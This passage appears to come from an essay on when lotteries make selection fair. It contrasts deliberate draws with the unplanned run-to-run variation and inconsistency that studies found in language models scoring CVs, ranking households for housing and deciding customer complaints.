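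A lottery makes selection less accurate if the scores are informative, but the loss can be small. Jain, Creel and Wilson tested a partial lottery on Swiss data about unemployed people, where the aim was to help those who would otherwise stay out of work for at least a year. Choosing the quarter with the highest predicted risk was right about 63% of the time. Drawing lots for half of the places, among people near the cut-off, reduced this by only 0.8%, because the predictions there were too rough for ranking to help much.

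Lotteries can also help when people apply one after another. An algorithm may save a good place for a better match who might apply later, and so treat two nearly identical applicants very differently. *Fair Online Resource Allocation* (2026) proposes drawing lots within each group of arrivals, so that similar people have similar chances even if their results differ.

Chance can also make a system harder to cheat. *Strategic Classification with Randomised Classifiers* (2025) shows that when people adjust their applications to pass a test, a rule with some randomness can work better than the best fixed rule. It notes that regulations in some fields may not allow such rules.

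### Where chance is unfair

Treating an assistant's ordinary variation as a lottery of this kind would be a mistake. Ul Haq, Rigoni and colleagues (2026), in *Fast, Cheap, and Fair?*, had models score the same 572 CVs seven times and compared the top five candidates in each run with the top five by average score. In a typical run, 18% of the places went to candidates outside the average top five with GPT-6.1 Sol, and 30% with GPT-6 Luna, so an applicant could miss an interview because of when the employer ran the model.

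Jain, Creel and Wilson consider a similar defence of human decision-makers, who also judge the same case differently from one day to the next. They reject it because nothing ensures that those variations match the strength of people's claims, and prejudice can concentrate the bad outcomes on the same groups. The objection applies equally to a model, since nobody has set the odds or checked that equally good candidates have the same chance. Some of the changes on the shortlists came from tied scores at the cut-off. An employer could settle those ties with an open draw and average the scores from several runs for everyone else.

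Unplanned variation also makes discrimination harder to detect. When Ul Haq and colleagues changed only a candidate's name or stated background, between 25% and 50% of the candidates on Luna's original shortlists dropped out. But running the model again with the same inputs also changed about 30% of places. Someone who ran the test once could mistake noise for bias, or miss real bias hidden in the noise.

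Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Can LLMs Rank?* that consistency matters in its own right. They studied models that rank homeless households for housing and patients for emergency care by comparing two cases at a time. A model may put household A ahead of B, B ahead of C, and C ahead of A. The final order then depends on how a program breaks the circle, which has nothing to do with who needs a home most. They consider such arbitrariness a harm even if no group does worse than another on average, and think it becomes morally serious when one system decides a great many cases. They also warn that a consistent model can still be biased.

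*Same Facts, Different Remedy* (2026) varied the wording and apparent writer of complaints while keeping the facts of each the same, and found arbitrary treatment in the decisions. In one model, the apparent writer explained only an estimated 1.6% of the variation in output for the same complaint. Most of the rest came from the wording, the order of the options and random noise.

Lotteries are fair only where people compete for something that not all of them can have. Jain, Creel and Wilson therefore exclude criminal justice, because a court has to decide whether each defendant is guilty, and one person's acquittal takes nothing from another. Customers who complain usually aren't competing either. If two customers bought the same faulty kettle and both are owed a refund under the shop's policy, the shop can pay them both and has no reason to leave either refund to chance.
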